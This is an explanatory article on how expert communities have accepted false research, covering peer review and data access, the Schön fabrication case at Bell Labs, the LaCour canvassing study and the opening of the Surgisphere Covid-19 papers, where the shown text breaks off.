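# Historical cases of expert communities accepting persuasive but false work

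## What expert acceptance means and what a referee can see

Researchers publish most of their results in specialist journals, which rely on peer review to choose among submitted papers. In peer review, specialists (called referees or reviewers) read a paper and advise an editor whether to publish it. Acceptance by an expert community is broader than approval by referees. A community accepts a claim when its members treat it as sound, which they show by publishing it, citing it, giving prizes for it or building on it. Expert communities have at times accepted claims that rested on invented data, parody, unsound statistics or a proof with a gap, and some of those claims stood for years.

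### From submission to use

Magdalena Skipper (2021), in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, described how papers are assessed at *Nature*, where she was editor in chief. An editor with research experience in the subject first reads the paper and asks whether it is new and whether the evidence, as presented, supports the conclusions. Editors reject many papers at this stage. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, reported that the medical journal *Anaesthesia* received 122 randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance) over nine months, and its editors rejected 44 of them without consulting a referee.

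*Nature* sends a paper that passes its editors' initial screening to two or three referees, or more if it spans several disciplines. The referees write reports, the authors revise the paper and reply, and the referees read it again, typically over several rounds. The editor then decides whether to publish it.

The editor decides whether to publish a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes common rules for medical journals, and under its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* an editor need not send a paper to referees and need not follow their advice, whether they recommend acceptance or rejection. The editor may also reject a paper after accepting it if doubts about its integrity come up. So "peer-reviewed" means that an editor consulted specialists, who may not have recommended publication.

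After publication, other researchers read the paper, some cite it, and a few try to use it. Readers can send criticisms to the journal, and if the problems are serious enough, the journal may retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it. The ICMJE rules mention a view that true peer review begins only on publication day. That view has some merit, because until then very few people have read the paper, and those few have seen rather little.

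### What a referee receives

A referee normally gets a paper's text, figures, tables, references and any supplementary files, but not necessarily its data or code. The ICMJE notes that journals' requirements vary. Some editors want an independent statistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper, while others only want the authors to state whether outsiders may have the data.

Bramley's figures give an idea of what referees see by default. Of 68 trials that *Anaesthesia* sent out for review, 53 manuscripts had no statement about whether the patient data were available, and 66 had none about the statistical code. When the journal asked, it received data for 59 trials and code for 24. For six trials, the request alone led authors to report errors in their manuscripts that they wanted to correct. Bramley did not check whether the data reproduced the published numbers, so his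 result concerns willingness to share, not correctness. But without the request, referees would presumably have been judging six papers with mistakes that the authors could find by looking again.

Referees do not always check the files they receive. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025) surveyed 452 professors in the United States and India. One respondent, an engineer, wrote that under time pressure they were not willing to run submitted code to check it. Referees also tend not to ask for missing files. In *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, an interview study, most participants who had reviewed papers did not request data or code unless the conference required authors to share them. They read the methods section closely and asked questions where it was unclear.

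Other material hardly ever leaves the laboratory. The US Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, and its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) lists what an institution may examine when it looks into an allegation: raw and processed data, laboratory notebooks, progress reports, theses, records of talks, and reports of lab meetings. A referee doesn't routinely see any of this, and has no samples or devices to test and no list of the analyses that the authors tried and dropped. Such material can matter a great deal. When a committee investigated the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön in 2002, his original data files were gone, and it worked partly from plotting data that had survived inside early drafts.

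A referee also can't see a paper's history of rejections. Under the ICMJE rules, editors may not tell anyone except the authors and reviewers that they received a manuscript or what happened to it, and good practice is to delete rejected manuscripts. The rule protects authors' unpublished ideas, but it also prevents a journal that rejected a paper from telling the next one.

In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports on 180 manuscripts he handled as editor in chief of *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and 2019. In 41 cases the results struck him as too beautiful to be true, and he asked for the raw data before sending the paper to referees. He usually wanted the measurement for each sample and the complete images from western blots, a laboratory test that displays proteins as dark bands. Researchers withdrew 21 of the papers and resubmitted the other 20, but 19 of those had insufficient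 data. In nine cases the researchers supplied only some of the data or none, and in seven the data did not match the results in the paper. He rejected all 19 and sent the remaining paper out for review.

Fourteen of the 40 lost papers later appeared in other journals. Miyakawa then requested data for the twelve whose new journals required or recommended sharing it with readers on request. Ten author teams did not answer, one sent data for one sample per condition instead of the expected six, and one declined.

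Miyakawa suspects that some of these data never existed. He also lists more ordinary explanations, such as authors who did not care to gather the files or who preferred a journal that would not ask. He held no formal investigation, so his numbers are not a rate of fraud. Most of the gap between his numbers and Bramley's, where 87% of authors complied, probably comes from whom the editors asked. *Anaesthesia* requested data from nearly every trial that got past the first reading, whereas Miyakawa did so only for papers he already distrusted.

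Donald Levy, then editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, said in Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) that referees have to assume good faith, because once they admit the possibility of fraud it becomes nearly impossible to evaluate a paper. Marc Brodsky, who headed the American Institute of Physics, described the referee's job as making sure that a paper reports physically reasonable phenomena and gives enough detail for others to question the results. A referee who works this way takes the evidence as given and asks what follows from it, which can expose a bad inference but is unlikely to reveal that nobody took the measurement.

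### Degrees of acceptance

"The experts accepted it" can describe several different situations. In the weakest case, one editor or a small editorial group has agreed to print something. The journal *Social Text* accepted the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 parody this way, with no outside referee.

The approval of two or three referees is worth more, since they know the subject and may catch what an editor would miss. But they all read the same manuscript, so three approvals add almost nothing to one as evidence that the authors obtained the data they report. Outsiders have mostly had to guess what the referees asked. Nature (2025) now publishes the referees' reports and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it prints, so readers can at least see how hard the questions were.

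Wide citation shows that many researchers found a claim useful or believable, but not necessarily that any of them checked it. Chakravorti and colleagues asked professors what makes a published finding credible to them, and the most frequent answers were the study's design and its theoretical basis. Engineers also looked for open data and code, and social scientists looked at sample size. The reputations of the author and journal counted too, particularly in the United States. Apart from the data and code, a reader can get all of this from the paper itself. One political scientist relied on careful description as a signal of credibility but conceded that it can hide careless work. A paper with a thousand citations may therefore have been checked only by three referees who each read it once.

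Once other groups build on a result, they have something to lose if it is false. They tend to notice a missing effect if their next experiment depends on it. More than half of the respondents in both countries said they had tried to repeat someone else's work, many of them before extending it. Only about 15% of those in India and 34% of those in the United States reported that the results held up. The researchers had emailed about 8,700 people, so the respondents may well be those with a grievance. Few journals regularly publish such attempts, so much of this knowledge stays private.

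*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) gives an example of how slow this kind of testing can be. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set a target for storing hydrogen, and one group reported that carbon nanotubes met it. Some researchers tried and failed to get the same values, while others reported high values from their own experiments. A 2003 article reviewed the earlier measurements and reported new ones, which later work replicated. Nobody had called any of these studies a replication. Follow-up work tests a claim only if the results would have been different had the claim been false, and a second group that shares the first group's mistake or hopes may simply reach the same conclusion.

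### Four kinds of false or unreliable work

Fabrication means reporting data or results that were never obtained. US regulations class it as research misconduct, along with falsification (tampering with real data or results) and plagiarism. A hoax paper may also contain invented data, but its authors believe the paper is false or worthless and submit it to test whether a journal will accept it. Hoaxers usually plan to reveal the deception, whereas fabricators hope it is never revealed.

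Honest error includes a mislabelled sample, a wrong formula or a proof with a step that does not follow. The regulations exclude it from misconduct, but in a paper it can look just like fabrication, since a wrong number may be a mistake or may have been made up. The Office of Research Integrity therefore sends investigators to the underlying records. It suggests asking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it is isolated or part of a pattern, and, if there are many mistakes, whether most of them pushed the data toward the author's hypothesis.

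The last group, findings that fail to replicate, needs more care. Replication means testing the same claim again with new or independent data. The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, distinguishes replication from two related checks in its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data, and testing its robustness means running other reasonable analyses on the same data. Outsiders often cannot attempt either check, because data were available for only 24% of the 600 social and behavioural science papers the project assessed.

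A failed replication casts doubt on the original claim but does not refute it. The National Academies list poor practice as one reason for a failure, along with several innocent ones: chance, natural variability in what is being studied, uncontrolled conditions, and unknown effects.

Some arithmetic shows how much chance alone can do. Suppose that specialists give a claim even odds of being true, and that a replication would detect a true effect 80% of the time. Suppose also that its false-positive rate, how often it reports an effect when none exists, is 5%. If it finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

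0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

That greatly weakens the claim. But if earlier evidence had put its probability at 90%, the same failure would leave it at about 65%, still more likely true than not. The National Academies therefore advise judging a claim by the whole body of evidence, and add that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct.

The word "failed" can mislead. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The National Academies point out that an original study at 4.9% and a repeat at 5.1% then count as a success and a failure, although the two may have found nearly the same effect.

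### The selection problem

Researchers can study only the false work that somebody has exposed. Martin Blume, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, told *Physics Today* that its *Physical Review* journals received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year but hardly ever saw a hint of fabrication, "although we don't know what's not being caught."

The exposed cases are probably not typical either, because spectacular claims draw many attempts to repeat them, while dull ones may draw none. Miyakawa makes a similar point about his own suspicions. He asked for data when the error bars were too short or the effects too large, so he would have missed a more careful fabricator who reported modest effects and realistic noise.

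Researchers have tried to estimate the total in other ways. Miyakawa cites a pooled analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while about 14% reported falsification by colleagues. He also cites a visual screening of 20,621 papers that found problematic figures in 3.8%. The first figure is probably too low because people are reluctant to admit misconduct. The second may count the same colleague more than once, and the screening could detect only manipulation that left a visible trace. Replication projects are also hard to generalize from because, as the National Academies observe, researchers did not choose the studies at random.

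Known cases can therefore show how false work passes, but not how often. They also lack a comparison group. Even if most exposed frauds came from respected laboratories and agreed with current theory, so do many sound papers, and we cannot tell from the cases alone whether either trait makes a paper more likely to be false. A well-documented case can still establish that a particular check was in place and that a false claim got through it.

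Five features matter most in the cases that follow. A result may fit what specialists already expect, so they have little reason to doubt it. Specialists may trust a colleague, or whoever holds the data, instead of checking. An author may imitate a field's language and favoured conclusions so well that readers mistake the imitation for a contribution. A researcher may try several analyses and report only the one that gives the wanted result, knowingly or not, and the referee doesn't see the others. And an argument, usually a mathematical proof, may take so much work to follow that hardly anyone checks every step.

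## The Schön case: fabricated results that fitted physicists' expectations

Jan Hendrik Schön was a German physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American company Lucent Technologies. Between 1998 and 2002 he and his colleagues reported that carbon-based crystals and plastics, most of which barely conduct electricity, could act as superconductors, lasers and extremely small transistors. *Science* and *Nature* published many of the papers, and some physicists expected the work to win a Nobel Prize. In September 2002 a committee that Bell Labs had appointed found that Schön had manipulated and misrepresented data. Physicists had believed him partly because his results were close to what their theories suggested.

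### The claims and why physicists believed them

Schön came to Bell Labs from the University of Konstanz to work under Bertram Batlogg, a respected specialist in superconductivity. Another colleague, Christian Kloc, grew unusually pure organic crystals, which Schön made into devices and measured.

Most of the devices were field-effect transistors, which Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes as a kind of sandwich, with a crystal at the bottom, a thin insulating layer (usually aluminium oxide) in the middle, and a metal electrode called the gate on top. A voltage on the gate repels charges of the same sign inside the crystal and leaves an excess of the opposite charge at its surface. Two more electrodes drive a current through that charged surface. Raising the gate voltage increases the charge there, and the Bell Labs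 group said it could collect enough to turn an insulating crystal into a metal and, at low temperature, into a superconductor, which carries current with no resistance.

Physicists normally add charge to a material by doping it chemically, mixing in atoms that give up or take electrons. In *Turning Insulators into Superconductors*, a commentary on one of the group's papers in *Nature*, Phillips (2000) explained that a gate would be better because it leaves the spacing of the molecules unchanged, so an experimenter can vary only the charge. A gate also confines the charges to a thin sheet, and research on such sheets had already led to two Nobel Prizes.

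The reported superconducting temperatures also fell in the order that theory suggested. In a superconductor, electrons travel in pairs, and in the standard theory vibrations of the crystal hold the pairs together. Earlier calculations had indicated that this effect weakens as a molecule gains more of the mobile electrons found in carbon rings. Anthracene has three rings, tetracene four and pentacene five, so anthracene should superconduct at the highest temperature and pentacene at the lowest. According to Physics Today (2000), the group reported roughly 4.0, 2.7 and 2.0 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) for anthracene, tetracene and pentacene respectively.

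Phillips pointed out the agreement and an exception. The same rule ranked carbon-60, a ball of sixty carbon atoms, last, yet chemically doped carbon-60 was known to superconduct at 33 kelvin. He suggested that the number of states available to the electrons might explain the discrepancy, but added that this would be hard to measure. The theory was specific enough to make the ordering look right, but it left enough room for other factors that the exception did little to weaken the claim.

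The group's most spectacular results then came from carbon-60. Chemists had made it superconduct by adding electrons, but at no higher than 40 kelvin. Many researchers expected better results from removing electrons, which leaves positive "holes", but nobody had managed this chemically. *Superconductivity at 52 K in hole-doped C-60* (2000) gave the theoretical reason for expecting a higher temperature in its abstract, and reported a record for the material. *High-temperature superconductivity in lattice-expanded C-60* (2001) reported another record, 117 kelvin, with the molecules moved further apart, and noted that the rise followed the trend in earlier carbon-60 compounds.

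Physics Today's *The Quantum Hall Effect—in Pentacene?* (2000) recounts how Batlogg stunned a meeting of the American Physical Society with "textbook curves" of effects that nobody had dreamed of seeing in organic materials. Paul McEuen of Cornell University, who later helped to expose the fraud, told Peter Weiss of *Science News* that he had thought the work was the best he had seen in his career. The claims were startling as engineering but fairly conventional as physics, so a specialist might wonder how anyone had built such a device and still recognise every curve it produced.

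### How the copied curves came to light

Schön published 45 papers in 2001, according to Sarachik (2009), a review of *Plastic Fantastic*, the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich's book on the case. In October and November of that year, the group announced a transistor made from a single layer of molecules and then one made from a single molecule.

Two physicists, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, were trying to patent a gentler way of attaching electrical contacts to organic molecules. According to an Institute of Physics release, *Lessons from Schon* (2009), they found duplicated data in Schön's work while consulting it to show what was new about their own. In April 2002 researchers at Bell Labs alerted the Princeton physicist Lydia Sohn, and she and McEuen began comparing graphs.

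Two papers on different materials contained curves with identical noise. Electrical measurements pick up small random fluctuations, so even two devices that behave alike on average will not produce the same noise. McEuen then found part of the same curve in a paper from 2000 on a third material. Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002) reports that this version was larger by a factor of five. Schön replied that he had mixed up some figures, and he published a correction. But McEuen and Sohn had found further matches, and six papers were now under suspicion. Schön was the only author named on all six.

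Bell Labs managers had heard about problems in Schön's work the previous autumn and had blamed them on sloppiness and bad record-keeping. This time they appointed a committee of five, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, and promised to publish its findings.

### What the committee found

The committee had allegations about 25 papers and chose 24 allegations to examine in detail. It concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of them (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). Six more were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. These figures are counts of allegations, some of which overlapped, not papers, although several later accounts refer to 16 fraudulent papers.

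The committee sorted the allegations into three classes: substituted data, unrealistic precision, and results that contradicted known physics.

The clearest substitution concerned polythiophene, a plastic. One figure showed its electrical resistance at four densities of surface charge, with superconductivity appearing at the highest. The committee found the plotted numbers inside an early draft and, as Physics Today reported, compared the curves for the two highest densities. At every temperature except one,

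R₁ = 3.96 × R₂,

where R₁ is the resistance at the lower of the two densities and R₂ the resistance at the higher.

Two real curves might be roughly proportional, but each reading has its own random error. If the error were 1%, the ratio between two independent curves would vary by about 1.4% from point to point. A ratio that stays fixed at 3.96 means somebody produced both curves from one set of numbers. The only exception was below the temperature at which the material supposedly became superconducting, where the two curves had to differ for the claim to make sense. Schön acknowledged that the data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen. The committee called this an unambiguous case of misconduct.

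The main example of unrealistic precision came from an unpublished but widely read paper on the oxide layers. Any insulator breaks down in a strong enough electric field, and the field required varies between samples. Schön's values followed a bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them. A small set of real measurements is uneven even when the underlying distribution is smooth. If 100 samples are expected to fall within some range, the actual number will typically be off by about 10 (the square root of 100), or 10%. Reducing the error to 2% takes 2,500 samples in that range alone. The bell curve was also odd because specialists had expected a different shape.

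The third class included a curve from the 52-kelvin paper. It showed resistance dropping abruptly as carbon-60 became superconducting, whereas a nearly two-dimensional layer of charge should change more gradually. When the committee enlarged the curve, one of 20 in a single figure, it found that the part above the transition came from a mathematical formula. Schön admitted the substitution, telling the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," but insisted that he had measured the transition itself.

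The committee could not say whether any of the effects had been real. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data files, saying that his computer lacked space. His working devices had been damaged or thrown away, and the machine that made his oxide layers no longer produced layers as good. The report therefore proves that he misrepresented data, but the conclusion that the effects never occurred rests on the missing records and on everyone else's failure to reproduce the effects. Sarachik, a condensed-matter physicist who was president of the American Physical Society in 2003, calls the claims "sheer fabrications". Schön maintained that he had observed the effects and that others would one day reproduce them.

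Bell Labs fired him as the report came out. Journals retracted the papers, and he eventually lost his doctorate.

### Using theory to invent data

Garisto's *September 2002* (2022), which draws on Reich's book, traces the misconduct to Konstanz, where Schön began smoothing his data to match accepted values. At Bell Labs, his first organic transistors gave underwhelming results, and he altered a plot to make the current look much higher. Journal editors then became more interested.

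This agrees with a pattern that David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist who taught research ethics, had noticed in other cases. His *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* (2002) argues that people who fake data think they already know the right answer and mean to add a truth to science without doing the experiment properly. If so, a fabricator works from the same theory that referees use to judge whether a result is plausible, so comparing his result with the theory won't expose him. He can also leave out the awkward numbers that an honest experimenter might get and have to defend.

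Sohn told Salon for its 2002 article *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* that Schön's data were too clean and matched what one would expect from theory rather than from an experiment. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate and former Bell Labs director, confessed to "extreme gullibility" and thought that physicists should have become suspicious almost immediately. Both spoke after the duplicated figures had surfaced, when it was much easier to see the clean data as a warning. Before that, clean curves could just as well have suggested excellent crystals and a careful experimenter.

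Some of the results did not fit physicists' expectations. Jeong-O Lee, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tried to repeat the work on molecular transistors, told the university's newspaper Delta that the molecules were too short to work by the usual field effect. She took the claim seriously anyway because of Bell Labs' reputation, and concluded that the group had either found a new mechanism or made a huge mistake. Leo Kouwenhoven, a professor at Delft, said in Delta's *Finally, We've Caught Hendrik* that the results did not obviously contradict any fundamental law. The doubts were mostly about how the devices could work at all, and a ready answer was that Schön was exceptionally good at making them.

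### Why failed repetitions did not refute him

By the middle of 2002 no group had reproduced the main results. Many of those who failed blamed their own technique, at least at first. Douglas Natelson of Rice University, who tried to make polythiophene superconduct, told Garisto that he had thought of himself as a beginner, even as he struggled to see how anyone could do it. Arthur Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Schön had "magic hands". Robert Dynes, a physicist in San Diego, suspected that the Bell Labs group was keeping a secret.

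There was a respectable reason to think this way. Goodstein explains that results in the field depended heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepared the sample, so a failure with one sample proved nothing. Schön's claims depended above all on the oxide layer, which had to survive enormous electric fields. He had begun making these layers in Konstanz while waiting for an American visa, and he kept using the same machine after he moved, supposedly because he knew it well. Physicists estimated that superconductivity needed up to 80 million volts per centimetre, but Ramirez's layers broke down at around 15 million. A group whose layers broke down that early could not create the conditions needed to test the claim.

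The calculation in the previous section assumed that a replication would detect a true effect 80% of the time, and a single failure then cut even odds to about 17%. Suppose instead that specialists think only one competent group in ten could make the device work, even if the effect is real. After one failure the probability that the claim is true is still

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

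Ten independent failures would lower it only to about 0.37. If all ten groups failed for the same reason, such as a poor oxide layer, their results together would count as little more than one failure. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a belief in Schön's skill could weaken the evidence that should have counted most against his claims. That belief was not unreasonable, since some experimenters are much better than others.

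Sending a working device to another laboratory would have solved the problem, because researchers there could have tested the effect without matching Schön's skill at making the device. No working device survived for the committee to test.

Doubts built up. Kouwenhoven's colleagues formed an email group to exchange notes on what was wrong with the papers, and Ramirez was, in his words, "getting less comfortable". But a failure to repeat an experiment is not evidence of fraud, as Beasley stressed when the inquiry began. Frustration turned into an accusation only after researchers found copied noise, which no amount of skill could explain.

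### What co-authors owed

Schön had 20 co-authors on the papers in question. Others supplied starting materials, but with minor exceptions he made the devices, took the measurements and processed the data alone. Beasley and colleagues found that no co-author or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. Kloc had seen him make measurements and work long hours at the laboratory, which probably made it easier to trust him with the rest of the work.

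The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct. It had much more difficulty deciding whether they had met their professional responsibilities, because physicists had no accepted standard for this. It rejected the view that each author answers for a whole paper. It judged the co-authors by their expertise, seniority and part in the work, and concluded that most had done enough.

Batlogg was the difficult case. The committee said that he had acted properly once colleagues raised explicit concerns, but it left open whether he should have demanded exceptional proof for results bound to attract so much attention.

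Other physicists were more critical of Batlogg. Arthur Hebard of the University of Florida could not understand why he had never gone to Konstanz to watch. Natelson said that if a student had brought him earth-shattering data, he would have been in the laboratory turning the knobs himself. Batlogg at first compared himself to a passenger in a car that runs a red light. Sohn answered that Schön was a student driver and Batlogg was the one with the licence. In October 2002 Batlogg accepted that a co-author must ensure that data are valid, and wrote that he had asked for more data and details at the time but had not asked for enough.

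Goodstein defended the co-authors by arguing that scientists collaborate because they have different skills, and that collaborations would fail if everyone had to monitor everyone else's work. Kloc likewise said that he sent crystals to groups around the world and could not be present at every measurement.

That argument works better for Kloc than for Batlogg. Batlogg understood superconductivity, had supervised Schön, and presented the results at major conferences. Watching one important measurement from start to finish would have been little to ask of a collaboration announcing a new kind of superconductor. The American Physical Society afterwards drew up guidelines on co-authors' responsibilities. Bell Labs began to require archived electronic records and told its scientists to post manuscripts internally for technical comment.

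### Whether referees helped to improve the fraud

Reich obtained correspondence between editors and reviewers about 17 of Schön's submissions. In it, according to the historian of science David Kaiser's review of her book in American Scientist (2009), referees asked whether Schön had checked for a particular effect or measured a particular quantity, and so told him exactly what would convince a sceptic. He could then come back with results that matched their expectations. Reich wrote that the fraud turned peer review into an opportunity "for additional fabrication".

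Sarachik writes that his colleagues' enthusiasm sometimes steered Schön, who knew which claims would cause the most excitement. When he could not answer questions, he announced something even more dramatic.

These accounts are credible but not independent, since they all rely largely on Reich. She interviewed 125 scientists and editors and saw unpublished letters and drafts, yet Kaiser complains that her endnotes cite almost only published material, which makes her evidence hard to check. The letters can show that a referee asked for something and that Schön supplied it, but an honest author's letters would show the same. An honest author may need weeks to make another measurement, whereas Schön could supply one with very little effort. Stricter questions of this kind can therefore make a fabricated paper more convincing without making it any more likely to fail review.

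Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch specialist in superconductivity, said that he had raised objections to one of Schön's papers as a referee and that the journal published it anyway. He also complained that the papers kept coming with the same inconsistencies and no more detail. Kaiser reports that Schön's papers in *Science* appeared more than 25% faster than the journal's average, and that its editors accepted at least one paper on a single referee's report, against their written policy.

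Donald Levy, the journal editor who argued that referees must assume good faith, answered "No" when asked whether they should have detected this fraud. He said that screening every paper for fraud would badly damage scientific progress. Kouwenhoven also thought it wrong to blame reviewers, and Klapwijk pointed out that the duplicated figures were in separate papers, which may have gone to different reviewers.

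This is a good defence for the copied curves. A referee with one manuscript could not have seen the match, and the committee needed the plotting data to establish the factor of 3.96. The defence is weaker for the missing experimental detail, because anyone who read the papers could see that it was missing. Klapwijk's account also suggests that at least one referee did his job and that an editor overruled him.

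### Whether the system worked

Beasley said that the investigation showed that "science still works", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible*. Goodstein also concluded that the system had worked. The public report and Schön's dismissal came about five months after Sohn and McEuen had the matching figures, which is fast for a case on this scale.

Reich agreed that scientists had corrected the record but denied that science had corrected itself. Researchers in dozens of laboratories had struggled to replicate the work, but only a couple of researchers became whistle-blowers, after they happened to come across an unlikely piece of evidence. If Schön had invented new noise for each figure, the doubts might have continued for years.

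Nobody seems to have added up the cost carefully. Salon reported that an estimated 100 groups were working on Schön's results and that physicists had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to reproduce them. The Institute of Physics release mentions at least a dozen laboratories and millions of dollars. Lee and her colleague Günther Lientschnig tested more than 1,000 devices over about six months, and almost all short-circuited. Doctoral students and young researchers had tied theses and job prospects to effects nobody could find.

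Some of the effort was useful anyway. Alberto Morpurgo of Delft had begun to study organic crystals soon after Schön's first papers appeared, and he denied that he had wasted his time. Four years later he co-wrote a review of research on real transistors made from single organic crystals (Gershenson, Podzorov and Morpurgo, 2006, *Colloquium*).

Sarachik notes that other researchers have since used different methods and materials to achieve a number of the effects Schön claimed. Reich saw a danger that if somebody had confirmed one of his claims with genuine data before the exposure, Schön might have received credit for the discovery. This is a realistic prospect when a fabricator takes his results from good theory, because good theory is often right. Physicists would also have had less reason to re-examine his graphs.

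## How trust in colleagues and data holders replaces checking

Everyone who handles a paper with several authors can reasonably suppose that somebody else has seen the data. The senior author assumes that the colleague who ran the study has the records, and the colleague's adviser assumes that the senior author has gone through them. Editors and referees who recognise a respected author's name assume that this author checked the data before signing, and readers assume that the editors asked about it.

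Schön's co-authors at least knew that he had a laboratory and real crystals. Researchers won wide attention with findings that supposedly came from a survey firm in 2014, a private hospital database in 2020 and an unnamed company in 2024. Almost nobody who vouched for these findings had seen the original records.

### The canvassing study

Michael LaCour, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote *When contact changes minds* with Donald Green, a Columbia University political scientist well known for promoting experiments in his field. The paper, published in *Science* (LaCour and Green, 2014), reported that 41 canvassers, 22 of them gay, had talked to voters about same-sex marriage. An online survey, which the voters supposedly thought was unrelated, measured their opinions before and afterwards. Gay and straight canvassers both reportedly changed minds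 at first, but only the gay canvassers had a lasting effect. Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes* gives the size of that effect as 0.4 on a five-point scale immediately and 0.8 after nine months.

Schön had reported what theory suggested, whereas LaCour's result contradicted a large body of research showing that political opinions barely changed or soon changed back. But many people wanted it to be true. The Los Angeles LGBT Center, which supplied the canvassers, had developed this kind of conversation and wanted proof that it worked. Newspapers and public radio covered the study, and activists elsewhere changed their methods.

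Green's name did much to overcome doubts about the result. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford psychologist who studies attitude change, found the result implausible when a radio producer described it to him. After seeing that Green was an author, Krosnick said he no longer doubted it because he trusted Green completely.

Green, the senior author, had analysed only the cleaned files that LaCour gave him. Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) quotes his explanation that he lacked ethics approval from Columbia for the study and so took care not to touch the primary data. The approval requirement, meant to protect survey participants, thus gave him a respectable reason not to check whether anyone had been surveyed.

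Others checked parts of LaCour's work, but not the raw data. Green asked Alex Coppock, a graduate student at Columbia, to help with the analysis. According to Bartlett (2015), in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*, Coppock checked the code thoroughly and praised the analysis as principled and straightforward, but he too had only the cleaned data. David Sears, a senior professor at UCLA, signed the application for ethics approval, although he had no supervisory role and later could not remember signing. Dave Fleischer, who ran the canvassing programme, recalled LaCour showing him survey responses apparently arriving live on a laptop. Several people told Bartlett that each senior scholar may have assumed another was guiding LaCour, when he was more or less working alone.

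David Broockman, a graduate student at Berkeley and a former student of Green's, admired LaCour's study and wanted to run his own version. In 2013 he estimated that the survey must have cost about $1 million, or about $100 for each of roughly 10,000 respondents. Most of the polling firms he approached could not do such a survey. When he obtained the data in late 2014, they looked too orderly. Friends and advisers mostly told him to keep quiet, since a young researcher had little to gain from challenging a colleague. He posted his doubts anonymously on a message board, and the moderator deleted them.

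In May 2015 Broockman and his fellow student Joshua Kalla began a pilot survey in Miami. They wrote to 13,878 voters, and after a week only about 100 had agreed to take part. LaCour had reported that 12% of those he invited joined his survey and that he reinterviewed nearly 90% of them. On 15 May Broockman and Kalla tried to contact the employee who had supposedly helped LaCour at the survey firm, hoping to learn the firm's methods. According to *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), the firm replied that it did not know the project, had never employed anyone of that name, and could not have done much of the recruitment described in LaCour's paper.

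The next day Kalla found a 2012 national survey whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's first round. The later rounds looked like the same answers with random noise added. Broockman and Kalla, now working with the Yale statistician Peter Aronow, sent their report to Green on 17 May. LaCour's adviser, Lynn Vavreck, then asked LaCour for the raw data, and he couldn't produce them. Green wrote to *Science* that nobody could trace the data to any source file in Qualtrics, the survey software LaCour said he had used. WGBH's *An author of paper about changing minds on gay marriage seeks retraction* (2015) quotes his letter.

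*Science* retracted the paper on 28 May. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) gave two reasons: LaCour had not paid respondents as claimed, and the funders named in the paper had not supported it. LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that the payment and funding claims were false. LaCour did not agree to the retraction and stood by his findings. He said that he had destroyed the raw data under university policy, but the policy he linked to required only the removal of information that identified respondents. Broockman and his co-authors told iMediaEthics that nothing in his defence meaningfully addressed their concerns.

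The exposure of LaCour's study removed the evidence for its claim but did not show that the claim was false. Broockman and Kalla later ran a real experiment in Florida on attitudes to transgender people. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that voters who talked about the subject for about ten minutes were more accepting three months later than voters who had talked about recycling. But the canvasser's gender identity made no difference, whereas LaCour had reported that only gay canvassers produced lasting change.

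### The Surgisphere papers

Surgisphere was a small American company that claimed to hold detailed patient records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. Its founder, the surgeon Sapan Desai, co-wrote two papers on Covid-19 that leading medical journals published in May 2020.

The first, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covered 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals and reported no sign that common blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors raised the risk of death. This relieved many doctors, because some had feared the drugs might help the virus enter cells.

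The second, in *The Lancet*, covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of those who received neither hydroxychloroquine nor chloroquine, malaria drugs that doctors were trying against the virus, 9.3% died, compared with 18.0% of those who received hydroxychloroquine alone. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the authors reported that hydroxychloroquine was associated with roughly a one-third higher risk of death. President Trump had promoted the drug on thin evidence, and many doctors already suspected it did more harm than good. The database also seemed to give an answer within weeks, while randomised trials were still recruiting. Within days of publication, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

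Mandeep Mehra, a Harvard cardiologist, was the lead author of both papers. His co-authors on the *Lancet* paper included Frank Ruschitzka, who headed cardiology at the University Hospital in Zurich. According to the paper's list of contributions, Desai collected and analyzed the data. His co-authors contributed medical knowledge, and both they and the journals lent the work their reputations. Neither the co-authors nor the journals had an independent way to confirm that the records existed.

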